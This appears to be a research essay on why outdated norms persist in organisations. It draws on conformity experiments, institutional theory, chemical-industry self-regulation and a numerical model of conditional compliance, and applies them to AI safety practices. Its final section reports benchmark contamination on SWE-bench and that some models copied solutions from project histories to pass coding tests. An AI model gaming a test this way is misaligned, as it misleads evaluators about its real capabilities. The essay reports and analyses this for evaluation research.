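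Newcomers adopted the moderate standard almost completely while planted participants were present, but they began to drift from the extreme standard before all the planted participants had left. When only one planted participant remained, 69% of the newcomer's estimates fell inside the extreme range, compared with 95% for the moderate range.

| Generation without planted members | Moderate: estimates inside 9–15 inches | Moderate: median (inches) | Extreme: estimates inside 15–21 inches | Extreme: median (inches) |
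|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11.2 | 63% | 16.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 10.5 | 28% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 74% | 10.2 | 18% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 72% | 9.5 | 5% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 65% | 10.0 | 2% | 7.5 |
| 6 | 37% | 8.2 | 1% | 6.5 |
| 7 | 37% | 8.1 | 1% | 7.0 |
| 8 | 27% | 7.5 | 2% | 6.0 |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth row's group had ever heard a planted participant. All four members had learned the standard from other volunteers, yet 72% of their estimates still fell inside the moderate range and only 5% inside the extreme one.

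### How much survives each generation

The table lets us calculate an average retention rate, the share of conformity that survives each replacement. Conformity to the moderate standard fell from 91% to 27% over the seven replacements between the first and eighth generations. If the same fraction *r* survived each time, then 91 × *r*⁷ = 27 and *r* is about 0.84. Conformity to the extreme standard fell from 63% to 5% over three replacements, so 63 × *r*³ = 5 and *r* is about 0.43.

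At those rates, about half of the conformity to the moderate standard would remain after four generations, but only about 3% of the conformity to the extreme standard, which halves in less than one generation. A quarter of the group changes each generation, so four generations amount to a complete turnover of members.

The decline was uneven, which the averages don't show. At a steady 0.84, the moderate standard would have fallen to about 45% by the fifth generation, but it was still at 65%. It then dropped to 37% in one generation. Anyone judging from the first five generations would have overestimated how durable the norm was. With only two groups in each condition, though, a sudden slide in one of them could have caused most of that drop.

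Counting estimates inside a range also exaggerates the difference in how fast the two standards decayed. The extreme standard started further from what people saw for themselves, so the same proportional drift would carry it out of its range sooner. It is fairer to compare how far each group's median was from 4.5 inches, where the medians of the groups without planted participants settled. Over seven replacements, that distance shrank from 6.7 inches to 3.0 for the moderate standard, which kept an average of about 0.89 of it per replacement. For the extreme standard it shrank from 12 inches to 1.5, or about 0.74 per replacement. The extreme standard still decayed faster, but the gap between these rates is much smaller than the gap between 0.84 and 0.43.

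MacNeil and Sherif's own statistics support the same conclusion. The pattern of change across generations differed significantly between the conditions when they analysed the medians, but not when they analysed the share of newcomers' estimates inside the original range. The volunteers were all male high school students aged 16 to 19 who did not know one another. The order of the results is probably reliable, because other experiments agree with it, but the retention rates are not a sound basis for forecasting how long a norm will last in a company.

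### Easy and difficult procedures

Weick and Gilfillan replaced the light with a number game in 1971. Without communicating, three players each chose a number between 0 and 10 and tried to make the numbers add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. Two players could always choose 5, for example, and leave the third to make up the difference. Weick and Gilfillan gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced the players one at a time for 11 generations.

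MacNeil and Sherif report that groups had swapped the complicated procedures for easier ones by the fourth generation. The easier procedures lasted to the end, although the players had plenty of equally easy alternatives. A norm can last without being the best option, as long as nobody gains much by changing it. The game may also have helped the procedures last, because a player who switched alone would have spoiled the total for everyone.

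The experimenters explained the complicated official procedures, but not the false standards for the light, to every newcomer, much as a company might in staff training. The procedures still did not last. If the result carries over to AI developers, a laborious safety check will need more than staff training to survive.

### Giving the norm to an office

Lynne Zucker, who later co-wrote the civil service study, thought people would treat a standard differently if it seemed to belong to an organisation rather than to whoever was in the room. *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (Zucker, 1977) returned to the moving light to compare three levels of institutionalisation. Some volunteers believed they were simply working with another person. Others were told that the task modelled a large organisation whose work continued as its members changed. In the third condition, the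 more experienced member also held an office, with the title "Light Operator".

Zucker measured how well the standard passed from one generation to the next, how closely people kept to it afterwards and how strongly they resisted attempts to change it. All three increased with the level of institutionalisation. The light and the false standard were the same in every condition, so a few words of instruction were enough to slow the decay.

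It is less clear why the words worked. Zucker argues that people treat an act attached to an organisation or office as a fact about the world, so they don't expect it to vary with the person performing it. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest that the instructions may have appealed to loyalty, since people conform more readily within a group they feel they belong to. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, lists another possibility, that newcomers may assume the other person is better informed. In a dark room, it makes sense to defer to someone called a Light Operator. An experimenter could test this by drawing lots for the title in front of the newcomer, who would then know that the Light Operator had no special knowledge.

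If Zucker's explanation is right, a company could protect a safety check by making it part of a permanent job. If deference to expertise explains the result instead, the protection would last only as long as colleagues believed that the person in the job knew more than they did.

How members hand down a norm may also affect how long it lasts. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which two players earned money only if they chose the same option, and each option favored a different player. Successive pairs who could read only a record of earlier choices and earnings never settled on a convention. Pairs whose predecessors advised them what to do, and why, developed conventions that held for long periods and then changed abruptly. But players always earned more by agreeing, so the conventions never lost their basis, and the experiment is better evidence about how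 people settle on a practice than about how long an obsolete one lasts.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The 14-day limit on embryo research shows what can happen to a norm over decades when the stakes are real. In 1979 an ethics board advising the American government proposed that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. About a dozen countries eventually passed similar laws, and scientists elsewhere often followed the limit as a professional standard.

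The 14-day limit hardly restricted researchers at first because embryos rarely survived in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days, and both stopped before day 14 to comply with the limit. Some scientists then called for a longer limit, arguing that studying the following two weeks could help explain miscarriages and birth defects.

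In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed research on human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. It set no new limit and called for public discussion of whether to allow such work. Studies could go ahead after specialist review if a country's laws permitted them and the public broadly supported them. In November 2024 the British fertility regulator recommended extending the legal limit from 14 to 28 days, but only Parliament can make that change, so the recommendation did not alter the limit.

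The reason for the rule still applied after 2016. Its defenders had pointed to the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears at about day 14 and marks the beginning of the body's layout. After that stage an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard it as the start of an individual. Before laboratory methods improved, nobody could do what the rule prohibited. The improvement made the rule a real constraint without changing the argument for it.

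The history fits Weick and Gilfillan's result fairly well, since the limit went largely unchallenged while it was easy to follow and came under pressure once it no longer was. Writing the limit into law seems to have mattered too. The scientists' own society loosened its standard five years after the technical advance, while Britain's statutory limit was still in force three years later. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of the law from that of the moral argument, which many people still find convincing.

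### Turnover and persistence in real organisations

In laboratory experiments, norms with no other support usually decayed. They lasted longer when they were easy to follow, close to what people would have done anyway, or attached to a formal position. Evidence from working organisations is more mixed.

Goodman and Dean (1982), in *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change*, reviewed a decade of projects to improve productivity and working life, many of which began successfully but did not last. They also explain why decay is easy to misdiagnose. In one organisation, workers on each shift started talking to their counterparts on the next. By the second year they did so only when there was a production problem, and later each crew sent one representative. Goodman and Dean thought one could not infer from the drop in conversations that the practice was dying, because both the frequency and the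 form of a behaviour can change as it settles in. MacNeil and Sherif's measure could not detect such adaptation because it counted any estimate outside the original range as a departure.

*Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, found much more persistence. In a large dataset on corporate culture, strong cultures tended to stay strong over the following decade, and weak ones tended to stay weak. Most of the variation in culture reflects lasting differences between firms, which the paper traces to the period around each firm's founding. But the conditions that suited a firm's culture may have lasted as well, so the study leaves open how long a culture survives once its basis has gone.

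Staff turnover may account for part of the difference. Hood and Sherif report that people who had formed their estimates of the light's movement in a group still held to them 28 days later, and even after a year. So the standard in the replacement experiments probably faded mainly because new people diluted it, not because its holders forgot it. A safety team that loses a quarter of its members each year would take a year to pass through one laboratory generation, and a team with lower turnover would take longer. This comparison is rough, since losing one influential member can matter more than losing several others.

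### What the experiments leave out

Each newcomer in the dark room saw the light 30 times in the first generation alone, and so had 30 chances to notice that it did not seem to move very far. Companies rarely check their practices against reality that often. Tolbert and Zucker point out that assessing existing arrangements takes resources, which biases organisations towards keeping them. Experience corrects norms about rare disasters even less, because a year without a catastrophe can follow from too much caution or too little. The right amount of caution about advanced AI is very hard to judge, and MacNeil and Sherif argue that highly arbitrary norms can survive only where the thing they refer to is hard to judge.

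The volunteers also had little reason to care about the answer. They wanted to do well in front of others and to settle their own uncertainty, but the standard was not part of their identity. MacNeil and Sherif acknowledge this limit, writing that attitudes on matters such as politics and religion may last for generations even after they have become harmful. Some people join AI companies because they worry about catastrophic risk, and they would probably defend a safety practice harder than a teenager would defend an estimate of 12 inches.

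The experiments can't show how much a legal duty helps a practice to last, because no law required anyone to say that the light had moved 12 inches. Zucker even argued in a 1987 review that sanctions tend to make people take a practice less for granted, because they infer from the threat of punishment that attractive alternatives exist.

Financial incentives could shorten or prolong a norm's life among developers. The volunteers saved nothing by abandoning the false standard, but a developer that drops a slow evaluation may release its model weeks earlier. A developer may also keep an evaluation it no longer values because a large customer asks for the results. The volunteers had almost no reputation at stake either. Three strangers heard each estimate, and nobody published it or compared it with the person's promises from the year before.

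The groups also worked in isolation, so members of a group that still said 12 inches never learned that another group was saying 5 without harm. AI developers watch one another closely. If one dropped an expensive test and suffered no visible consequences, its rivals could follow within months, long before staff turnover would have ended the practice.

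## Which theories explain why outdated norms stay in place?

In laboratory groups, false standards with nothing to support them usually faded within a few generations. A norm that outlasts its reason by decades in a working organisation probably has some support that most of those groups lacked. Constructivists look for that support in shared meanings. They argue that people keep an outdated practice because it has come to seem like a fact, a proven truth or the mark of a respectable organisation. Two rival explanations do not depend on shared meanings. Switching may take more money or effort than it saves, or each organisation may comply only because it expects the others to.

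Knowing why a developer keeps a safety practice helps predict whether it will last. Engineers who run a test out of habit may keep running it when it becomes more expensive, but stop when a new manager asks what it is for. If the company runs the test to avoid criticism, the manager's question may not end it, but a rival's decision to drop the test might.

### Habits that newcomers meet as facts

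In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann trace institutions back to ordinary habits. Suppose two people open a workshop, and one buys the materials while the other keeps the accounts. Each comes to expect the other to carry on in the same way, but they know they could easily change the arrangement because they invented it. A third person who joins later never saw it begin, so she sees buying and accounting as separate jobs and assumes that is how the workshop runs. Once she has explained this to a fourth person, the arrangement starts to look fixed to the founders too.

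Newcomers don't remember the problem that a norm solved, so someone has to tell them what the norm is for. Berger and Luckmann call such explanations legitimations. These may have little to do with why the founders adopted the norm. An engineer who joined an AI company in 2023 might remember an argument over whether to adopt a particular test, while one who joined in 2026 would find the test on the release checklist, next to a reason that somebody wrote later.

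Berger and Luckmann's account implies that turnover should strengthen a norm, because the people who remember choosing it leave. Turnover weakened the false standards in MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, but newcomers there could judge the light for themselves, whereas the newcomer to the workshop can't see how the work would go under a different arrangement. The account should therefore apply best to practices whose results are hard to check. It is less useful for predicting when people will start to question a practice.

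### Past success as the correct way to think

Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave success a larger role. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985) describes three levels of culture. The top level is what a visitor can see, such as documents and office layouts. The second is the values that people state, and the third is assumptions that they no longer notice. When a founder's way of handling a problem has worked often enough, the group stops seeing it as one option among several and teaches it to new members as the correct way to perceive, think and feel about such problems.

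Schein's best-known case is Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker he advised for many years. Its engineers argued fiercely over competing projects, assuming the best idea would win. The company grew into one of the largest in its industry while its customers were technical experts who valued clever machines. When the market turned to cheap, standard computers, the company needed to choose a few products quickly, but its people went on arguing. Compaq bought it in 1998. Schein blamed the culture that had made the company successful, but several other makers of mid-sized computers failed in the same period, so the change in the market might be enough to explain its decline.

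If Schein is right, people will tend to explain away evidence against an established practice, for example by deciding that someone carried it out badly. Gradual turnover would probably do little to weaken the practice, since experienced members choose and train the new ones. A failure that threatens the organisation, or a leader from outside, would be more likely to end it. Safety practices can easily become entrenched in this way, since any year without a disaster looks like evidence that they work.

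### Formal rules that bring approval

Berger and Luckmann's idea also underlies the most influential account of rules that nobody follows closely, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Meyer and Rowan noted that researchers kept finding organisations that broke their own rules and failed to carry out their decisions, yet organisations everywhere were adding more rules, departments and programmes. They reasoned that if these additions did not control the work, they had to be useful in some other way.

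Meyer and Rowan argue that formal rules persist because they win approval from outsiders. They use "myth" to mean a widely accepted belief that some arrangement is the rational way to pursue a goal, which people hold without checking whether it works. A company may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors. If the company's plans fail, its managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Similarly, a No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Organisations that adopt the expected arrangements find it easier to raise money and survive.

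General rules often don't suit particular tasks, and different outsiders may demand incompatible rules. An organisation that refuses a rule could lose support, and one that follows it rigidly could do worse work. Admitting that the rule doesn't fit would damage the organisation's standing, and promising reform would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate. Decoupling avoids most of these problems. Managers keep the rule officially but leave the work to professionals, who do what seems practical. They also set vague goals and avoid collecting figures that would show the gap between the rule and the work. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on how many they cure.

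Outsiders help maintain the arrangement. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often accept credentials at face value, since a close inspection would imply that they doubt the organisation's good faith. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud, noting that staff who have publicly committed to a rule often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do more good or harm overall.

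An outdated rule can last for a long time under these conditions because keeping it takes little effort, while repealing it would attract attention. If following the rule becomes burdensome, developers are likely to leave the document unchanged and do less of the work it describes. This decoupling is likely to be most common where outsiders can't judge results for themselves, as with tests for dangerous abilities.

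### A test in the chemical industry

Decoupling is hard to study because outsiders rarely see what companies do in practice. The American chemical industry is an exception, since its plants must report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to study Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association created in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless conduct by some also hurt those that were careful.

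Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Much like frontier safety policies, the codes required companies to set goals and assign people to them, but let each company choose its own targets. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check it. Antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on each other. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for breaking the codes.

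King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. For each year, they estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, then scored every plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. This let them compare a small paint factory with a large fertiliser works.

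Firms were more likely to join if they were large, well known, or more polluting than others in their branch. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year when King and Lenox compared firms and 0.021 when they compared plants. Both differences were statistically significant. When they controlled for the fixed characteristics of each firm or plant, the estimates were still negative but no longer significant. That method estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that membership made firms worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them better.

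The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. In the simplest comparison of firms, the yearly improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. The comparisons of plants are more favourable to the programme and suggest that members also sped up noticeably, though still by less than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped most among non-members, by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to them.

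Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict a code that every member has signed but that has no detectable effect on toxic releases. The figures can't show whether managers meant to deceive anyone. A company with a poor record may have joined to deflect criticism, or it may have believed that filling in the annual assessment amounted to progress. The codes also covered more than toxic releases. And the programme was hardly outdated, since the public distrust that produced it remained. The study is good evidence that a formal rule can exist without changing how work is done, but it offers little evidence about how long such a rule lasts once its purpose has gone.

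### Later evidence on Responsible Care

The companies that joined Responsible Care may have differed from those that didn't in ways that King and Lenox couldn't measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. In an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they illustrate their method with Dow Chemical. If political pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

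By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, because the earlier version found an increase in only some of its tests. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The programme's record on accidents looks better. Estimates for 2,963 plants over the same years suggest that membership made accidents 69% less likely, although a different statistical method gives an effect less than a quarter as large. Members may have done better on accidents because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, they carried out the parts of the code that also served their own interests and neglected the rest. Similarly,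 more frontier safety policies commit developers to protecting model weights than to testing models exhaustively.

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation probably needs well-informed outsiders to impose penalties. As a contrasting case, they cite the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which by one detailed account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could reveal its findings to the federal regulator, which once ordered a plant to shut down. It also had fewer companies to supervise, and they competed less. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance.

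Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Membership may already have reduced accidents, leaving less for certification to achieve. But the result also suggests that a certificate can become another of the formal structures Meyer and Rowan described. AI companies that hire outside auditors could get the same result if the auditors mainly check that procedures exist.

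### Rules that become ends in themselves

Outdated rules can also survive because people follow them too faithfully, unlike decoupled rules, which people barely follow. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore examine why bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank sometimes defeat their own stated aims. They trace many of these failures to the same general rules and specialised staff that make bureaucracies useful.

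Officials may come to treat a procedure as the goal. The United Nations has a well-practised routine for holding elections in countries recovering from war, and an election has become a sign that a mission succeeded. Officials have therefore held elections despite evidence that it was too soon. Barnett and Finnemore argue that voting in Bosnia ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent.

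Officials may also apply a rule to cases it doesn't fit. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund prescribed roughly the same budget cuts and high interest rates as in Latin America, though the Asian governments had not been overspending. The Fund later admitted that this had made matters worse. Yasushi Akashi, a United Nations envoy who had avoided using force with some success in Cambodia, kept to the same principle in Bosnia, where critics say force could have protected civilians.

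Such errors last longer when the organisation gets little feedback on its results. Some organisations have no competitors and no agreed measure of success, and people with the same professional training tend to notice and miss the same things. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer who thought the United Nations had arranged its reviews of the Somalia mission so that nothing embarrassing could emerge.

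These tendencies make failure more likely but not inevitable. Barnett and Finnemore expect them to be worst where the mission is vague, feedback is weak and professional cultures are strong. They offer their cases as illustrations, and the demands of powerful governments could plausibly explain some of them instead. They also attribute the normalisation of deviance, in which exceptions gradually become routine, to bureaucracy. Because their theory covers both rigid rule-following and the slow erosion of rules, it can explain most outcomes afterwards but needs further details to predict one.

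AI companies face far more competition than the United Nations does, but it may not affect their safety teams, because customers can't easily tell a good evaluation from a poor one and many of the staff come from one research community. A team used to tests designed for chatbots might keep using them on agents that act on their own, and report the results with more confidence than the tests still justify. The theory also suggests that the team would find a new purpose for an old test sooner than give it up.

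### When switching costs too much

An outdated practice can persist without any of these causes if replacing it would cost more than it would save. Economists call it "path dependence" when an early choice makes later alternatives more expensive. Paul David's standard example, from 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned that layout because most machines had it, and manufacturers kept building it because most typists knew it. Each new user gave the next one more reason to choose the same layout, an effect economists call increasing returns. The layout is still in use long after the mechanical problems of early typewriters disappeared.

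Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a faster rival layout was poor. If they are right, QWERTY has lasted partly because replacing it would bring little benefit, much as the easy procedures lasted in Weick and Gilfillan's number game. To call a surviving practice inefficient, one has to show that a better one was available and would have justified the switch.

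A developer that has put every model since 2023 through the same test can compare their scores. Replacing the test would break the series, and the engineers would have to build new tools, learn to interpret the results and explain the change to regulators. A manager could therefore agree with every criticism of the old test and still have good reason to keep it. People often treat the money already spent on a test as a reason to continue, but it is not a good one.

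Path dependence and constructivism predict different outcomes if the company has to rebuild its testing system for some unrelated reason. Path dependence implies that the old test will quietly disappear, because switching now takes little extra work. Constructivists would expect staff to probably rebuild the test in the new system if they regard it as part of doing the job properly.

### Complying because others do

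The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people follow a social norm on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they ought to follow it too and may blame them if they don't. Someone who meets both conditions may comply without thinking that the norm does any good. Because the difficulty of abandoning the norm comes from other people's reactions, it can vanish quickly if those people change their minds.

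A norm can persist even when everyone privately doubts it. Each person sees the others comply, assumes they believe in it and keeps quiet, which misleads the others in turn. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found an example in Saudi Arabia, where husbands have typically had the final word on whether their wives work. Most of the young married men they surveyed privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. The men whom the researchers told the true level of support became more willing to help their wives look for a job, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for one.

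The men had only needed to change their beliefs about other people's opinions, not their own opinions. A safety norm could fail just as quickly if a survey or leaked memo showed that most developers thought it pointless. Disclosure could also strengthen the norm if developers privately valued it more than they thought their rivals did.

### An example with twelve firms

A small calculation shows how a norm can lose its basis while everyone goes on complying. All the numbers are invented. Twelve firms each decide whether to follow a safety practice that costs 6. At first the practice brings a firm a direct benefit of 4, which is not enough to pay for it. A firm that complies also wins approval worth 10 times the share of the other eleven firms that comply. It follows the practice as long as

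direct benefit + 10 × (number of others complying ÷ 11) > 6.

| Others complying | Approval | Total with a direct benefit of 4 | Total with a direct benefit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.8: leaves | 1.8: leaves |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6.7: complies | 2.7: leaves |
| 6 | 5.5 | 9.5: complies | 5.5: leaves |
| 7 | 6.4 | 10.4: complies | 6.4: complies |
| 11 | 10.0 | 14.0: complies | 10.0: complies |

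While the direct benefit is 4, a firm complies if at least three others do. Suppose all twelve have adopted the practice, and then the technology changes and the direct benefit falls to 0. Each firm still gets 10 in approval for a cost of 6, so they all keep complying. An outsider counting compliant firms would find twelve before and after the change.

But a firm now stays only if at least seven others do, instead of three. If four firms leave for unrelated reasons, each of the remaining eight still sees seven others and stays. If a fifth leaves, each of the remaining seven sees only six others, which brings 5.5 in approval against a cost of 6. All seven then have reason to leave, and each departure gives the rest more reason to follow. Before the benefit disappeared, the norm could have survived eight departures.

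The collapse depends on the first five firms staying out, perhaps because their costs have risen. If they cared only about approval, they would want to return, since a firm outside sees seven other firms complying, while a firm inside sees six.

A collapsed norm is also hard to revive. Even if the danger came back and the direct benefit returned to 4, no firm would restart the practice alone, because 4 is less than 6. Three firms would have to start together before a fourth had a reason to join.

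If all the firms are privately sceptical, the norm can end without any of them defecting first. Approval is worth 10 only because each firm believes that the others care about the norm. If the firms learned that the others don't, and the value of approval fell to 5, even a firm with eleven compliant rivals would give up 6 to gain 5 by complying.

Real firms differ in how many others must comply before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that such differences can matter more than the average. For example, the least committed of the twelve firms might comply only if all eleven others do, the next only if ten do, and so on down to the most committed firm, which would comply alone. The rest stay if the least committed firm leaves, but if the most committed firm leaves, the firm that needed eleven others follows, then the firm that needed ten, until none are left. In general,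 when a firm leaves, every less committed firm follows. This is one reason to expect more damage when a developer known for its caution drops a practice than when a reluctant adopter does.

The example leaves out customers, governments and employees, whose approval doesn't depend on how many rivals comply. Their support would make the norm more stable than it is in the example.

### Where the predictions differ

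The explanations are easiest to tell apart when something changes. Most of the entries below are inferences from each mechanism, and the theorists did not state them in this form.

| Explanation | Staff turn over | Costs rise | A leading firm defects | The original reason is publicly withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit met as a fact | Norm strengthens, if newcomers can't check its results | Little change until someone asks what the practice is for | Norm weakens, because an alternative becomes visible | Little change if few people knew the reason, though the debate may start them thinking |
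| Taught assumption | Little change if experienced staff train the new ones | Staff look for savings elsewhere | Staff think the other firm has made a mistake | Staff explain the news away until a serious failure |
| Decoupled rule | Document stays | Document stays and the work shrinks | Document stays while outsiders expect it | Document stays until outsiders stop rewarding it |
| Rule as an end | Practice stays, because it belongs to a department | Department defends its budget | Little change | Department finds a new reason |
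| Path dependence | Little change, or easier to switch if the trained staff leave | Practice stays until switching is cheaper, then goes | Little change, unless the firms rely on a shared standard | No change, because the reason had stopped mattering |
| Conditional compliance | Little change if newcomers expect the same of others | Little visible change, then sudden collapse | Others may follow in a rush | Possible sudden collapse, if firms learn that others doubt the norm too |

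The explanations imply different responses when the reason for a norm is publicly withdrawn. If a respected group of scientists announced that a widely used test no longer measured anything, firms that had kept using it despite private doubts might abandon it within weeks, while a department that ran the test for its own sake would write a new justification. Outside observers can learn less from a rise in costs, because several of the explanations imply that a firm's published policy will stay the same for a while.

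More than one explanation can apply to the same practice. A company may adopt a test to please regulators, build tools around it and then hire people who have never worked without it. Regulators' approval, switching costs and habit would then all help keep the test in place, and removing any one of them might not be enough to end it.

### Whether "taken for granted" explains anything

Constructivist accounts may rename persistence rather than explain it. If the only evidence that people take a practice for granted is that they still follow it, then saying it lasted because they took it for granted is close to circular. Path dependence has a similar weakness if nobody measures the switching costs.

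Researchers can measure how far people take a norm for granted separately from how long it lasts, and at different times. Zucker varied the instructions in her experiment first, then recorded how long the standard lasted. Outside the laboratory, researchers have used written records. For *Roads to Institutionalization* (2006), Jeannette Colyvas and Walter Powell read three decades of correspondence about licensing inventions at Stanford University. In the early years, staff and scientists explained what they were doing and settled each case individually. Later they used standard terms and procedures and no longer felt a need to explain them. Sandy Green, Yuan Li and Nitin Nohria (2009) traced a similar change in American business writing about total quality management. Supporters spelled out less of their reasoning as the practice became accepted.

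These records show that one can measure how far people take a practice for granted without using its survival as evidence. They don't establish that taking a practice for granted makes it last. Total quality management later lost much of its popularity, so people can drop a practice even after they stop justifying it. A missing justification is also ambiguous, since writers may leave it out because everyone accepts it or because nobody remembers it.

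Researchers could help separate these possibilities by interviewing staff both publicly and anonymously about what would happen if the company stopped a practice. People who take the practice for granted will probably find the question odd in either setting. Those who comply only because others do are likely to defend the practice publicly but express doubts anonymously. If switching costs keep the practice in place, staff will probably complain about it openly.

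## Which AI safety practices have outlived the conditions they were designed for?

Nobody seems to have published interviews of that kind with the staff of AI developers. For five practices, though, there are enough documents to tell when conditions changed and whether developers or legislators carried on as before. The documents seldom include the reasons for carrying on, so most of the explanations are inferences.

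### Coding tests that models had already seen

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source software project and tests whether it can fix the code. A fix counts if it passes the project's own tests, which the model can't see. Many of the tasks turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies mostly quote the scores to sell coding tools, but the scores also matter for safety, because a model that can do a software engineer's work might help build its own successors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking this ability as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework.

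In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test were at fault. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the bug report, such as the name of a new function. OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, could recite the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, so the models must have seen those tasks in training. On 23 February it announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and urged other developers to stop too.

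The audit implies a rough ceiling on fair scores. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score 83.6%. A model that scores 96% fails only 20 problems, so it must have passed at least 62 of the flawed ones. Some of those passes may be legitimate, since OpenAI called the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and a good model can sometimes guess what a function should be called. But memory of the answers very likely played a part.

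Claude Opus 5 scored exactly that, 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 24 July. The card describes the benchmark's problems as ones that engineers had verified as solvable and doesn't mention the audit alongside the score, though Anthropic did leave the result out of its summary table. OpenAI seems to have followed its own advice, because a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' documents in June has Verified scores for four Claude models and none for GPT-5.5. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Vals AI, an outside evaluator, the top three models all scored between 96% and 97%, and the firm has also stopped running the test on new releases.

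OpenAI had recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced as a harder test built from code that models had not yet seen. Five months later, in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some tests rejected correct fixes, while others checked too little and passed incomplete ones, so nobody can correct the scores by adding or subtracting a few points.

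Others had noticed the faults sooner. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, appears to date from the day after OpenAI's recommendation, and someone who audited the whole set reported there that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI also had something to gain from the retraction, because it trails on the test. In R&D World's table, GPT-5.5 scores 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro and the weakest Claude model scores 69.2%. That is reason for some suspicion, but outsiders had found the same kinds of fault.

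Anthropic reported 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro for Opus 5 in the same month as the retraction, so it may not have had time to react. However, both companies had known of a problem for longer. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that in earlier launches they had published coding scores with footnotes about memorised answers.

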